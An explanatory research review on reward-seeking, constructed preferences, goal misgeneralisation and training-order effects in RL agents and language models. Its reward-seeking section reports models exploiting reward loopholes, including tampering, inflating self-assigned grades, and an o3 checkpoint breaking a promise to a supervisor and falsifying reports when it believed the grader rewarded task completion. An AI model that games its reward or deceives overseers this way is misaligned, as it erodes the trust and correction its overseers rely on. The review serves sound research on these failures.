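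He has withdrawn an argument he made in 2022, that an interest in reward would have to develop early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent would not yet have a concept of reward at that stage. This seems right for people, who care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward, and about machines that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. A model might also have learned to expect clever AI systems to seek reward, and act accordingly.

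*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* gives some support to the idea that reward training builds on what a model already represents. Researchers trained several language models in a maze designed to carry no particular meaning, and found that the training used an existing representation of how well or badly things were going relative to the model's goals. When they artificially activated the pattern associated with punishment during unrelated tasks, the models became more uncertain and more likely to refuse. This representation is not the same as the concept of a reward signal, and is even further from a desire for one.

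Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it. He has said that to prove him wrong, a credible published study would have to find a system that chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, in a wide range of situations. The preference would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples of reward-seeking. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

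### Whether trained models seek reward

Several experiments show that models learn to exploit a flawed reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with hidden loopholes, including one that allows reward tampering. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), two small models graded their own work. When the grades determined their reward, the models inflated them, especially when summarising text, without becoming more accurate. The inflation fell when the grades no longer affected reward, although some overconfidence remained. These results do not show what the models were pursuing. Reward strengthens whatever behaviour leads to it, including giving oneself high marks, and a model could learn to do this without any concept of reward.

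A better test would change what a model believes about reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with OpenAI's o3 model. They took copies saved at four points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained each one further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. The documents described what the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training, prefers, but never showed a model acting on those preferences.

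The researchers set the grader's preferences against someone else's in the documents, because a model that read only about the grader might have assumed that users wanted the same thing. One version of the model learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and another learned the reverse. The difference between the two versions shows whose preference the model follows. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference during reinforcement learning. The difference changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. A general increase in obedience to the documents would have affected those conflicts too.

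The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Saved copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
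| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The difference between the early and late models also appeared in a second test of falsifying reports.

The evidence that the tendency grows comes from only one training run, and the increase was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main coding tests. The method can also give wrong results. When Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please users, three of those four tests still suggested a slight preference for the grader. They attribute this to weak training. The method did correctly identify models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It also produced much higher scores for a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding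 tasks. On one coding choice, this model's average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results do not meet Turner's conditions. The models did not try to influence the reward signal, and most of the tests did not make them choose between reward and finishing the task. In the closest case, the late model that believed the grader rewards honesty kept its promise 91% of the time even though this meant giving up the task, but an honest model would have done the same. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

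Even so, the study is strong evidence against the broader claim that trained agents do not choose by forecasting reward. The late model's behaviour depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. Shard theory's account of learning could still be right. Working out what the grader will reward succeeds in many kinds of task, so reward would strengthen it more often than a skill that is useful in only one. Turner himself raised this possibility in 2022. *Physics of RL* explores it in a simple mathematical model, in which training in more environments usually leads, eventually, to reward-seeking.

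If that is what happened to o3, reinforcement learning left it with a lasting tendency to seek the grader's approval, and its honesty depended on what it believed would earn that approval. A developer who rewarded such a model for honesty might see it behave honestly without knowing whether it had come to value honesty or approval. The difference would matter once the model believed that the grader had changed or that nobody was grading it.

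## The view that preferences are constructed at the moment of choice

The first two views assume that people come to a choice with values already in place. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued instead that people often form a preference only when they need one, from whatever the question, the options and their memories bring to mind. A woman deciding what to pay for a bottle of wine may know only that she would gladly pay $5 and would never pay $30. At prices in between, she might decide either way.

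### An arbitrary first price

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that their answers might commit them to buying one of the products. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

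Ariely and colleagues explain both results by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. If the first price they consider falls inside the range, they accept or reject it for no strong reason, then treat that decision as a precedent. Someone who has just agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary wine will pay at least that for the better one. Her later prices are orderly because she keeps them consistent with the first, which was partly arbitrary. An economist who saw only that her offers rose with quality might conclude that she had known all along what each wine was worth to her.

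The students might have been guessing at shop prices, so the next experiments used something without a shop price. Participants listened to 30 seconds of an unpleasant high-pitched sound. Some then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, and the gap between them did not close with experience. When other participants bid in auctions, bids within each group moved closer together, but the difference between the bids of groups that had started with different numbers remained.

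The order of the questions mattered too. In a version with longer sounds and higher payments, half the participants priced the shortest sound first and the other half priced the longest first.

| Length of sound | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The two groups' opening prices were fairly close, although one was for a sound six times as long. Each group then adjusted from its opening price, so the group that went from shorter to longer sounds asked for more for every sound. In another experiment, people considered prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents for three similar sounds, either in that order or in reverse. For the last sound, those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who had started at 90 asked for 63, so the first number outweighed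 the most recent one. A Bayesian learner who treated the three numbers as exchangeable evidence would have reached the same price in either order. Both experiments clearly show path dependence, but each took a single session, so they do not show that the effect lasts until the next day.

The first number had little influence outside the scale on which people were answering. It did not affect how annoying they ranked the sound compared with missing a bus or having a blood test, and it did not detectably affect whether they would rather hear the sound or have a finger squeezed in a vise. The effect also occurred without money. When people chose between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, they would listen for 82 seconds if the first question had mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it had mentioned three. They may have had a settled idea of which experiences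 were worse, but not of how much worse. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes lack even a prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, despite having tried a sample.

### Weaker effects in later experiments

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the product experiment in a university laboratory and found a much weaker effect. They gave 79 students random numbers from a computer and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each of six goods. The correlation between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. The random number had no detectable effect on the buying prices named by another 78 students, or on the prices that 108 students set for simple lotteries.

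Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with unpleasant sounds and found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Across later studies, the effect is moderate. It tends to be larger outside laboratories and when the first number isn't random, and smaller when people are selling. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from procedure. People may also doubt that their social security number is arbitrary, since a third of participants in one earlier experiment thought it was informative. Even so, a threefold difference in price is not typical of the effect of an irrelevant number.

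Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but small, and suggest that it disappears for familiar things such as lotteries. But the median lottery price was $50 for an even chance of $100, $25 for a one in four chance and $10 for one in ten. These are exactly the average winnings, so many students had probably just calculated them. That would explain why the random number didn't affect their prices, and the calculation doesn't require a stored preference either.

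### How choosing can change a preference

Like a first price, a first choice might serve as a precedent. In the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists long took this as proof that choosing changes what people like.

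In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that the same result can arise when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a man's true ratings of two posters are 6 and 4, but on the first day he happens to rate both 5. He will probably choose the one he really prefers, and his second ratings will probably be closer to 6 and 4. The ratings move apart because his choice revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed.

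To remove this artefact, researchers compare the usual procedure, in which people choose between the first and second rounds of rating, with one in which they rate the items twice before choosing. In this control group, any gap in the second ratings between the items people later choose and those they reject must come from selection, because no choice has yet been made. If the gap is larger under the usual procedure, choosing has added to it. Enisman and colleagues (2021) combined the results of studies that controlled for the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences, but modestly.

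Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, looked for changes in value during a long series of choices. They reanalysed data from 30 people who priced 60 snacks and then made 210 choices between pairs. People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. When they saw the same pair twice, they were more likely to repeat their choice if the two occasions were close together. The usual explanation for inconsistent choices is that each snack has a fixed value that people read with some random error, but if those errors were independent, the time between the two occasions would make no difference.

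The researchers also tried raising the estimated value of a snack each time someone chose it and lowering it each time someone rejected it. The adjustment that best explained the choices averaged 18 cents, on a scale from $0 to $3. If the values were fixed, this method should work equally well on the choices in reverse order, but it worked better in the true order. The same was true of a second data set, but not of data from a study in which people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. Zylberberg and colleagues can only guess at the reason.

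These results count against fixed values, but they do not show that choosing caused the changes. Seeing French fries might remind someone that she wants salt, and the craving could then influence her next several choices. A simulation in which values drifted in this way, with no added effect of choosing, reproduced the main findings. The results also do not rule out stored values, because a stored value could drift as someone gets hungrier.

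### Choosing without a stored value

Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain usually computes values. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), define a value as a single number for what an item is worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good. People can choose without one. Suppose a woman choosing between two flats takes the cheaper if the rents differ by more than $50, and the larger otherwise. Flat A costs $1,000 and has 40 square metres, B costs $1,040 and has 50, and C costs $1,080 and has 60. She prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C, which would be impossible if she chose by giving each flat a single value and taking the higher.

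Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, respond more strongly to better options. But in an early experiment, the response to an option was weak when the alternative was better and strong when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv argue that such neurons signal the result of a comparison rather than the value that went into it. Others reply that the neurons may adjust their response to the range of values on offer. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, under which neurons that encode value should respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice as they do to one offer of 0.2 ml, and their response shouldn't change when familiarity alone makes an animal prefer one option.

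They suggest that the brain may learn a policy directly. In their example, a learner can take any of four actions, which bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It gradually strengthens the actions that turn out better than expected, and may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, though the fourth is just as good and different early results could have led it to favour that one. If both of the best actions became unavailable, its policy would not favour 2 drops over 1. The learner would have to learn again or work out a preference on the spot.

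Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that learners of this kind still need values in order to learn. After each series of actions, a basic policy learner changes the probability of an action in proportion to

R = r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards that follow, and g is the discount factor. For example, suppose a trip to the shop costs 1 in effort and leads to a meal worth 10 at the next step. With g = 0.9, R is −1 + 9 = 8, and the learner becomes more likely to go. If it used only the immediate reward of −1, it would learn to stay at home and go hungry. R is an estimate of the action's value. In many laboratory tasks the whole reward arrives at once, so reward and value are the same, and this may have made policy learning look value-free.

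However, the learner discards R once it has changed its policy. Fox and Loewenstein call such values "volatile" and accept that the learner does not consult a lasting store of them when it acts. The two sides also define "value" differently. Hayden and Niv mean the worth of a single item, while Fox and Loewenstein mean the total reward an action is expected to bring. Fox and Loewenstein's reply therefore leaves room for constructed preferences. GRPO similarly adjusts the model and keeps no separate record of what each answer was worth.

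A learner could also construct preferences from memories. In the model that Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, propose, people remember which options they had in past situations and which of them were acceptable. When they meet a new set of options, they give more weight to memories of similar sets. Suppose a man has found tea acceptable four times in five in cafés and one time in ten in bars, and has seen it equally often in both. If a new menu looks 75% likely to belong to a café and 25% likely to belong to a bar, his score for tea is

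0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625

If the menu's other drinks make it look 75% likely to be from a bar, the score falls to 0.275. His preference for tea has changed even though his memories of tea are the same. The calculation uses tallies of past occasions, so the order of those occasions matters only if it affects what he remembers or what he later chose.

### Discovered preferences

The economist Charles Plott gave the main answer to this view in 1996. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people do have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and real stakes to find out what they are. Their first answers in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive, so a random number can easily sway them. As people gain experience, their choices should come to reflect what they wanted all along.

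Both accounts predict that people's answers will become more orderly. In the experiment with three successive prices, 55% of participants initially agreed to hear a sound for 10 cents and 73% for 90 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the third question, the figures were 41% and 82%. Plott could say that the participants had discovered what the sounds were worth to them, while Ariely and colleagues could say that they were staying consistent with a price set by their first answers. The accounts differ on whether people who start from different numbers should end up at the same price, and participants in the sound experiments did not.

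But those experiments may not have given people enough chance to learn. Most lasted about 25 minutes, and participants got less experience when the starting price was high. Over nine rounds, the 50-cent group heard an average of 2.8 sounds and earned $1.53, while the 10-cent group heard 4.5 and earned $2.16. Someone who asked for too much missed a payment she might have been glad to accept, and her high price worked like a learning trap because she had no way to find this out from the procedure.

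Plott's hypothesis fits the evidence better for ordinary goods. Alevy and colleagues found that irrelevant numbers had no effect on what people at a market would pay for peanuts and collectible sports cards. People who often buy a good have had many chances to regret paying too much or offering too little to get it. But they may also remember the usual price, so stable offers don't prove that the underlying preference is stable. A better test would start people from different numbers, give them long experience of something without a market price, and see whether the prices they put on it converged.

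### Telling construction from noise

If a man's stored price for hearing a sound is 50 cents and he reads it with random error, the average of many answers should be close to 50 cents, whatever number he saw first. But the averages for the 10-cent and 50-cent groups stayed 20 cents apart, and random error alone cannot explain that gap. It also cannot explain why people repeat recent choices more often than older ones. Slow changes in a stored value, caused by hunger or mood for example, could explain the repetition. They shouldn't explain the gap, because experimenters formed the groups at random.

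The first number may have changed how people translated their dislike of the sound into money, not the dislike itself. Their stable rankings of the sound against other annoyances support this interpretation. The most informative experiments therefore vary something irrelevant at random, repeat the question many times, and collect rankings as well as prices. If only the prices shift, people probably have a stored order of preference and construct only the prices.

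### Consistency in language models

Language models raise the same problem. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and looked for numerical values that would predict their answers. They found that larger models were more consistent, with fewer cycles like the one among the three flats, and concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' answers to questions about cultural values were unstable when the question format changed.

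Both findings can be right. The business students ranked the products sensibly even though an irrelevant number shifted all the prices they would pay, and a model may likewise answer consistently within one format but differently in another. Averaging across formats can hide that difference. Mazeika and colleagues showed the model each pair of outcomes in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picked the first outcome would count as indifferent. This is reasonable if position only obscures a stored preference, but if the preference itself depends on how the question is put, the average describes a choice the model never makes.

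Researchers can separate these possibilities more easily in models than in people. A person's first answer affects the second, but a model with fixed weights starts each conversation with no memory of the last, unless its developers have added one. Researchers can ask the same question thousands of times to measure random variation, then change the wording, order or labels to see how much more the answers vary. A model that kept the same ranking throughout would have something close to a stored preference, even if that preference were only a policy. A model might also rank outcomes reliably but give unstable answers about how much of one it would trade for another, as people did with the sounds.

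## Does training order change what an artificial agent pursues?

In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin in a level full of obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something its designer did not intend. The reward was correct throughout training, but reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had always earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured one goal over the other.

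More varied training reduces goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to choose training levels deliberately. An agent's regret is the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. In theory, training that minimises the worst expected regret cannot produce goal misgeneralisation, whereas training that approximately maximises average reward can, because levels that expose the wrong goal may be too rare to affect the average. In tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but did not always find the ideal policy.

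If the training levels do not separate two goals, something else determines which one the agent learns. One possibility is what it learned earlier.

### Training maze agents in two stages

Brown and Young tested this with their maze agents. They trained some agents on one object, such as a red cross, and others on one object and then another, keeping the weights from the first stage. The main analysis covers 108 agents, and the full set of 298 includes agents that trained with a distracting second object in the maze.

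After training, each agent faced every pairing of 24 objects, 276 in all. The objects combined four colours with six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training. Brown and Young then gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If one object scores 400 points more than another, the agent should reach it first ten times out of eleven. Scores calculated from three-quarters of an agent's pairings correctly predicted which object it would favour in 89.7% of the remaining pairings where it had a clear preference. Each agent therefore behaved much as if it had a single ranking of the objects, with few cycles like the one among the three flats.

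Agents valued some features more than others. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses mattered most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.

Values from the first stage often persisted. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses came to value crosses, but still had a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in otherwise similar agents that had never trained on them. This was true whether or not the two goals shared a feature.

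When the goals did share a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it and weakened the effect of the new feature. For example, one agent trained only on red crosses, while another first learned to pursue red objects of a different shape. After training on red crosses, the second agent valued crosses much less than the first did, and valued red more. Shard theory would predict this, since it holds that reward strengthens whatever is already guiding the agent. The result also resembles *blocking* in animal learning. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

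The agents' rewards during training suggest how this happens. Rewards usually fell when the goal changed, then recovered quickly. In some cases they did not fall at all, because the new goal had a feature the agent was already pursuing. For example, an agent that already goes to red objects will reach a red cross without knowing anything about crosses, so the second stage of training has little to correct.

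When two goals shared a feature, an agent often valued a goal's unshared feature much less if that goal came second in training. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Why a shared feature makes order matter

Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model that gives each feature a weight. In a version where the agent learns about all features equally fast, an object's value v is the sum of the weights of its colour and shape. If the object is alone in a maze, the probability that the agent goes to it is

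e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training on an object moves its value to a fixed target. The model includes a bonus for varied choices, so training also lowers a value that is above the target. Training changes only the weights of the object's own features, all by the same amount. If the weights are the coordinates of a point, the points that give the object its target value form a flat surface. Training moves the agent's point to the nearest point on that surface. This move is called a *projection*.

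Suppose the target is 1, every weight starts at 0, and the goals are a red cross and then a black cross. The first goal's value must rise by 1, split equally between the weights for its color and shape. The second goal is then already worth 0.5 because it has the same shape, so the weights for its color and shape rise by a total of only 0.5.

| Training so far | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
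| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Black cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both agents end up valuing crosses equally, but each prefers the colour it met first. If they had to choose between a red ring and a black ring, the first agent would choose red 56% of the time and the second 44%. The fixed-rate learner in the worked example did the opposite, giving more weight to recent rewards. Here the earlier goal has more influence because, after learning it, the agent has less left to learn from the later one.

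If the second goal were a black ring, neither of its features would have gained any weight in the first stage. The agent would finish with weights of 0.5 for cross, red, ring and black, whichever goal came first. Training on black rings would also leave the weights for red and cross unchanged, so the values learned from the first goal would persist. Learned values can therefore persist in this model without path dependence.

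Whether later training removes the effect of order depends on what the agents train on. If the two crosses keep alternating, the difference between the red and black weights halves with every further stage, and both agents approach weights of 2/3 for cross and 1/3 for each colour. If both agents instead train only on red crosses, the first agent's weights for cross, red and black become 0.625, 0.375 and 0.25, while the second agent's stay at 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. Both now value red crosses at 1, so more training on red crosses changes nothing. The second agent continues to value black twice as much as the first, even though they behave identically in the environment where they train.

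The fitted model is more complicated. In it, the agent learns about some features faster than others. It learns about crosses about twice as fast as it learns about red, and more than five times as fast as it learns about black. Training on one feature can also change the value of another, so goals that share no feature can still affect each other slightly. Finally, the simulated training stops after a fixed number of steps, so values may not quite reach the target.

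### How much of an agent's preference depends on order

Brown and Young compared their model with one that left out the order of the training stages and another that used only the last stage. They also fitted each model to agents with one training stage and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. Lower figures in the last column are better, and treating every outcome as equally likely would score 0.378.

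| What the model uses | Correct predictions of the preferred object | Error in predicting two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage, in order | 87.7% | 0.185 |
| Every stage, ignoring order | 87.1% | 0.202 |
| Only the last stage | 77.3% | 0.264 |

Knowing about earlier training improves the predictions a lot, but knowing its order adds little. The agents' preferences are mostly what Page calls phat-dependent, meaning that they depend on which past events occurred but not on their order. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation in preferences.

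The average probably understates how much order can matter. The percentages include agents with only one training stage, which had no order, and agents whose two goals had nothing in common. Order made more difference to the predictions for two-stage agents. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not fully capture how order works, in which case comparing it with a version that ignores order would miss part of the effect. Even so, knowing what one of these agents trained on is more useful for predicting what it will pursue than knowing the order.

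### Chance differences between agents

All these results come from one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one type of maze. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, the number that fixes the random elements of training, so a difference between two agents could be due to chance.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) shows how large such differences can be. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the random seed, and then offered each one a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents preferred the line, which had the right shape, while others preferred the gem, which had the right colour. These preferences came from how the agents received colour and had little to do with shape. Each image was split into red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears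 in both the red and the green channel, so an agent that had learned to find the yellow line by its green component would also go to a green line. When they trained new agents against a black background and offered them a red line and a green line, the preferences split roughly evenly.

Of 512 agents trained on a white line, just one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experimenter who had trained only that agent could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the training method.

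Brown and Young reduce this problem in two ways. Their red, green and blue objects each use a single channel, so an agent cannot detect one of these colours through another's channel. They also argue that their many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for the lack of repeated seeds. This argument is reasonable for their averages, since luck should not consistently favour whichever feature came first. It is less convincing for their examples of individual agents, such as the one that kept its preference for blue diamonds.

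In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, however, the seed set both the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on, so some of what looks like luck may come from differences in early experience.

### Hidden traces of training order

The order of training can leave a trace even when the stages have no goals to compete with each other. Suppose a network takes one training step on a batch of examples A and one on a batch B, with step size a. Let g be the gradient for each batch, the direction in which its error rises fastest, and let H describe how that gradient changes as the weights change. After a step on A, the gradient for B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − a·H_B·g_A. The final weights in the two orders therefore differ by about

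a²(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B)

Each difference made by training order is tiny, but LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, argues that these differences add up if the order is consistent and tend to cancel if it is random. He trained networks on the same set of examples of an arithmetic task. Two networks that saw the examples in a fixed order on every pass reached 99.5% accuracy on new problems, the slower one after 659 passes. A network that saw them in a new random order on each pass had reached only 0.30% after 5,000 passes. Order had a large effect on whether a network learned a skill, but this does not show that order changes what an agent pursues.

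Another experiment tested whether a trace of the early order survives identical later training. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of networks with the same starting weights to recognise handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

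Within 10,000 shared updates, 16 of the 20 pairs had matched in accuracy, meaning that both networks were at least 97% accurate and no more than 0.2 percentage points apart. Mutlu then compared how the networks represented the same images internally, using a score that is 0 when two networks' representations agree perfectly. The matched pairs averaged 0.139. In a separate run of five pairs, the average was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000. Five pairs are too few for Mutlu to claim that the difference keeps growing, but it was not shrinking.

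The effect also appeared when both stages used the same digits. In another five pairs, the digits were upright in one stage and turned on their side in the other, and the representations still differed after the accuracies matched.

These differences in representation are not differences in values, because the networks were naming digits rather than choosing between outcomes. Two networks can also encode the same information in different ways. Mutlu tested for this by training new classifiers on each network's internal representations. With 500 examples of each digit, the classifiers performed almost equally well whichever network they used. With 50 examples, classifiers using the network that had learned the low digits first did slightly better, by about 0.6 percentage points, so the difference in representation may affect how easily a network learns something new.

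After 50,000 shared updates, the networks still gave different answers for 2.9% of images. Their error rates added up to only about 3.2%, so they must have made almost entirely different mistakes. Values could differ in a similar way, with two agents pursuing the same goals in training but different ones in unfamiliar situations. An experimenter could test this by giving pairs of maze agents opposite histories, training them identically for a long period, and then testing them on new objects.

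Mutlu also reports no comparison with pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the individual images in a different sequence. Any small change early in training might have a similar effect, so without this comparison it is unclear how much of the difference comes from reversing the two stages.

### Primacy bias and loss of plasticity

Before these experiments, *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported that agents fit their earliest experiences too closely, which makes later learning worse. It proposes resetting the last few layers of the network from time to time while keeping the agent's stored record of past experience. The agent loses what those layers had learned, but it can relearn from the whole record instead of building on what it learned first.

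Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the network fits early data too closely, and another is that its value estimates grow out of control because early data cover too few of the possible actions. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found evidence of both in simulated bodies trained to walk and run with random noise in their observations. The networks' ability to learn declined most early in training, although noise could help preserve it on easier tasks. Resets improved performance on the two hardest of the three tasks, but in the most difficult conditions, runaway value estimates were the main cause of failure.

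Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that networks can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. They trained image classifiers to tell apart two kinds of object, then two others, and so on for thousands of tasks. The tasks did not get harder, and the networks were up to 88% accurate on early ones. By the 2,000th task, they did little or no better than a much simpler linear network. This decline on new tasks is different from forgetting, which lowers performance on old ones.

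In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk using PPO, the algorithm that Brown and Young also used. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, the ant did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about three million steps. Many of the network's units had stopped responding to almost anything. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by combining a slight penalty on large weights with continual backpropagation, which continually resets a small fraction of the least-used units. *AltNet* (2025) nevertheless describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown.

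In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to reinforcement learning after pre-training. They trained a digit classifier on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then rewarded it for correct answers. The more unequal the original data, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare digits. They report that language models also stay close to their pre-trained features during reinforcement learning.

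Brown and Young note that loss of plasticity could help explain why early values persist and block new ones. But most work on plasticity measures how well an agent performs, not what it pursues. Their maze agents usually recovered quickly when the goal changed, so they had not lost the ability to learn. The projection model also produces blocking in a learner whose plasticity never declines, because the old value already brings in the reward. Training the maze agents with continual backpropagation would help separate the two explanations. If an agent that already pursued red objects still learned little about crosses, loss of plasticity would be an unlikely cause.

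## Does training order change the values of language models?

The maze agents trained in two stages kept traces of their first goal. Developers also train language models in stages, and they rely on later stages to correct opinions and habits the models learned earlier. Whether a correction works depends heavily on the training method, and a model whose answers have changed may still be easy to change back.

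### Survey opinions and five training paths

Liu and colleagues taught models opinions from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared Democrats with Republicans, two groups by education, and two by religion. For each pair, they kept only the questions on which the groups' most common answers differed, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained models on 25 rewordings of each question in one part of the set and used the rest to test whether the opinions spread to new questions.

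For each comparison, the researchers made eleven training corpora, in which the share of examples that came from one group's answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They then took three base models with seven or eight billion parameters, which had only learned to predict text, and trained them in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both DPO and GRPO in either order.

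Of the answers that matched either group's majority, the researchers scored each model on the share that matched the first group's. On questions covered in training, all five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the corpus. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers, for example, would typically side with Democrats on more than 70% of them. Answers to new questions moved in the same direction but by less, and they changed little once more than about 70% of the corpus came from one group. When models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the corpus.

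Models exaggerated least when they were trained with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, and much more when DPO and GRPO were swapped. Liu and colleagues conclude that the order of the two methods matters. However, the last stage used the unbalanced corpus and every earlier stage used a balanced one, so the swap also changed which method taught the one-sided opinions. Models exaggerated less on both paths that ended in GRPO than on the three that ended in SFT or DPO, so much of the difference probably comes from the method that taught the opinions, not from the order.

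Comparing the two paths that ended in GRPO gives better evidence of the effect of training history. Both models learned the unbalanced opinions in the same way, but the one that first had an extra, balanced round of DPO exaggerated them less. This suggests that earlier training can affect what a model learns in a later stage. It doesn't isolate the effect of order, because one model had an extra round of training rather than the same rounds in a different order.

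### Removing an opinion

Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to give eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings. The most Republican copy never sided with Democrats, while the most Democratic one sided with them 99% of the time. The researchers then tried to bring each copy back to an even balance by varying the mix of opinions in the last stage of training.

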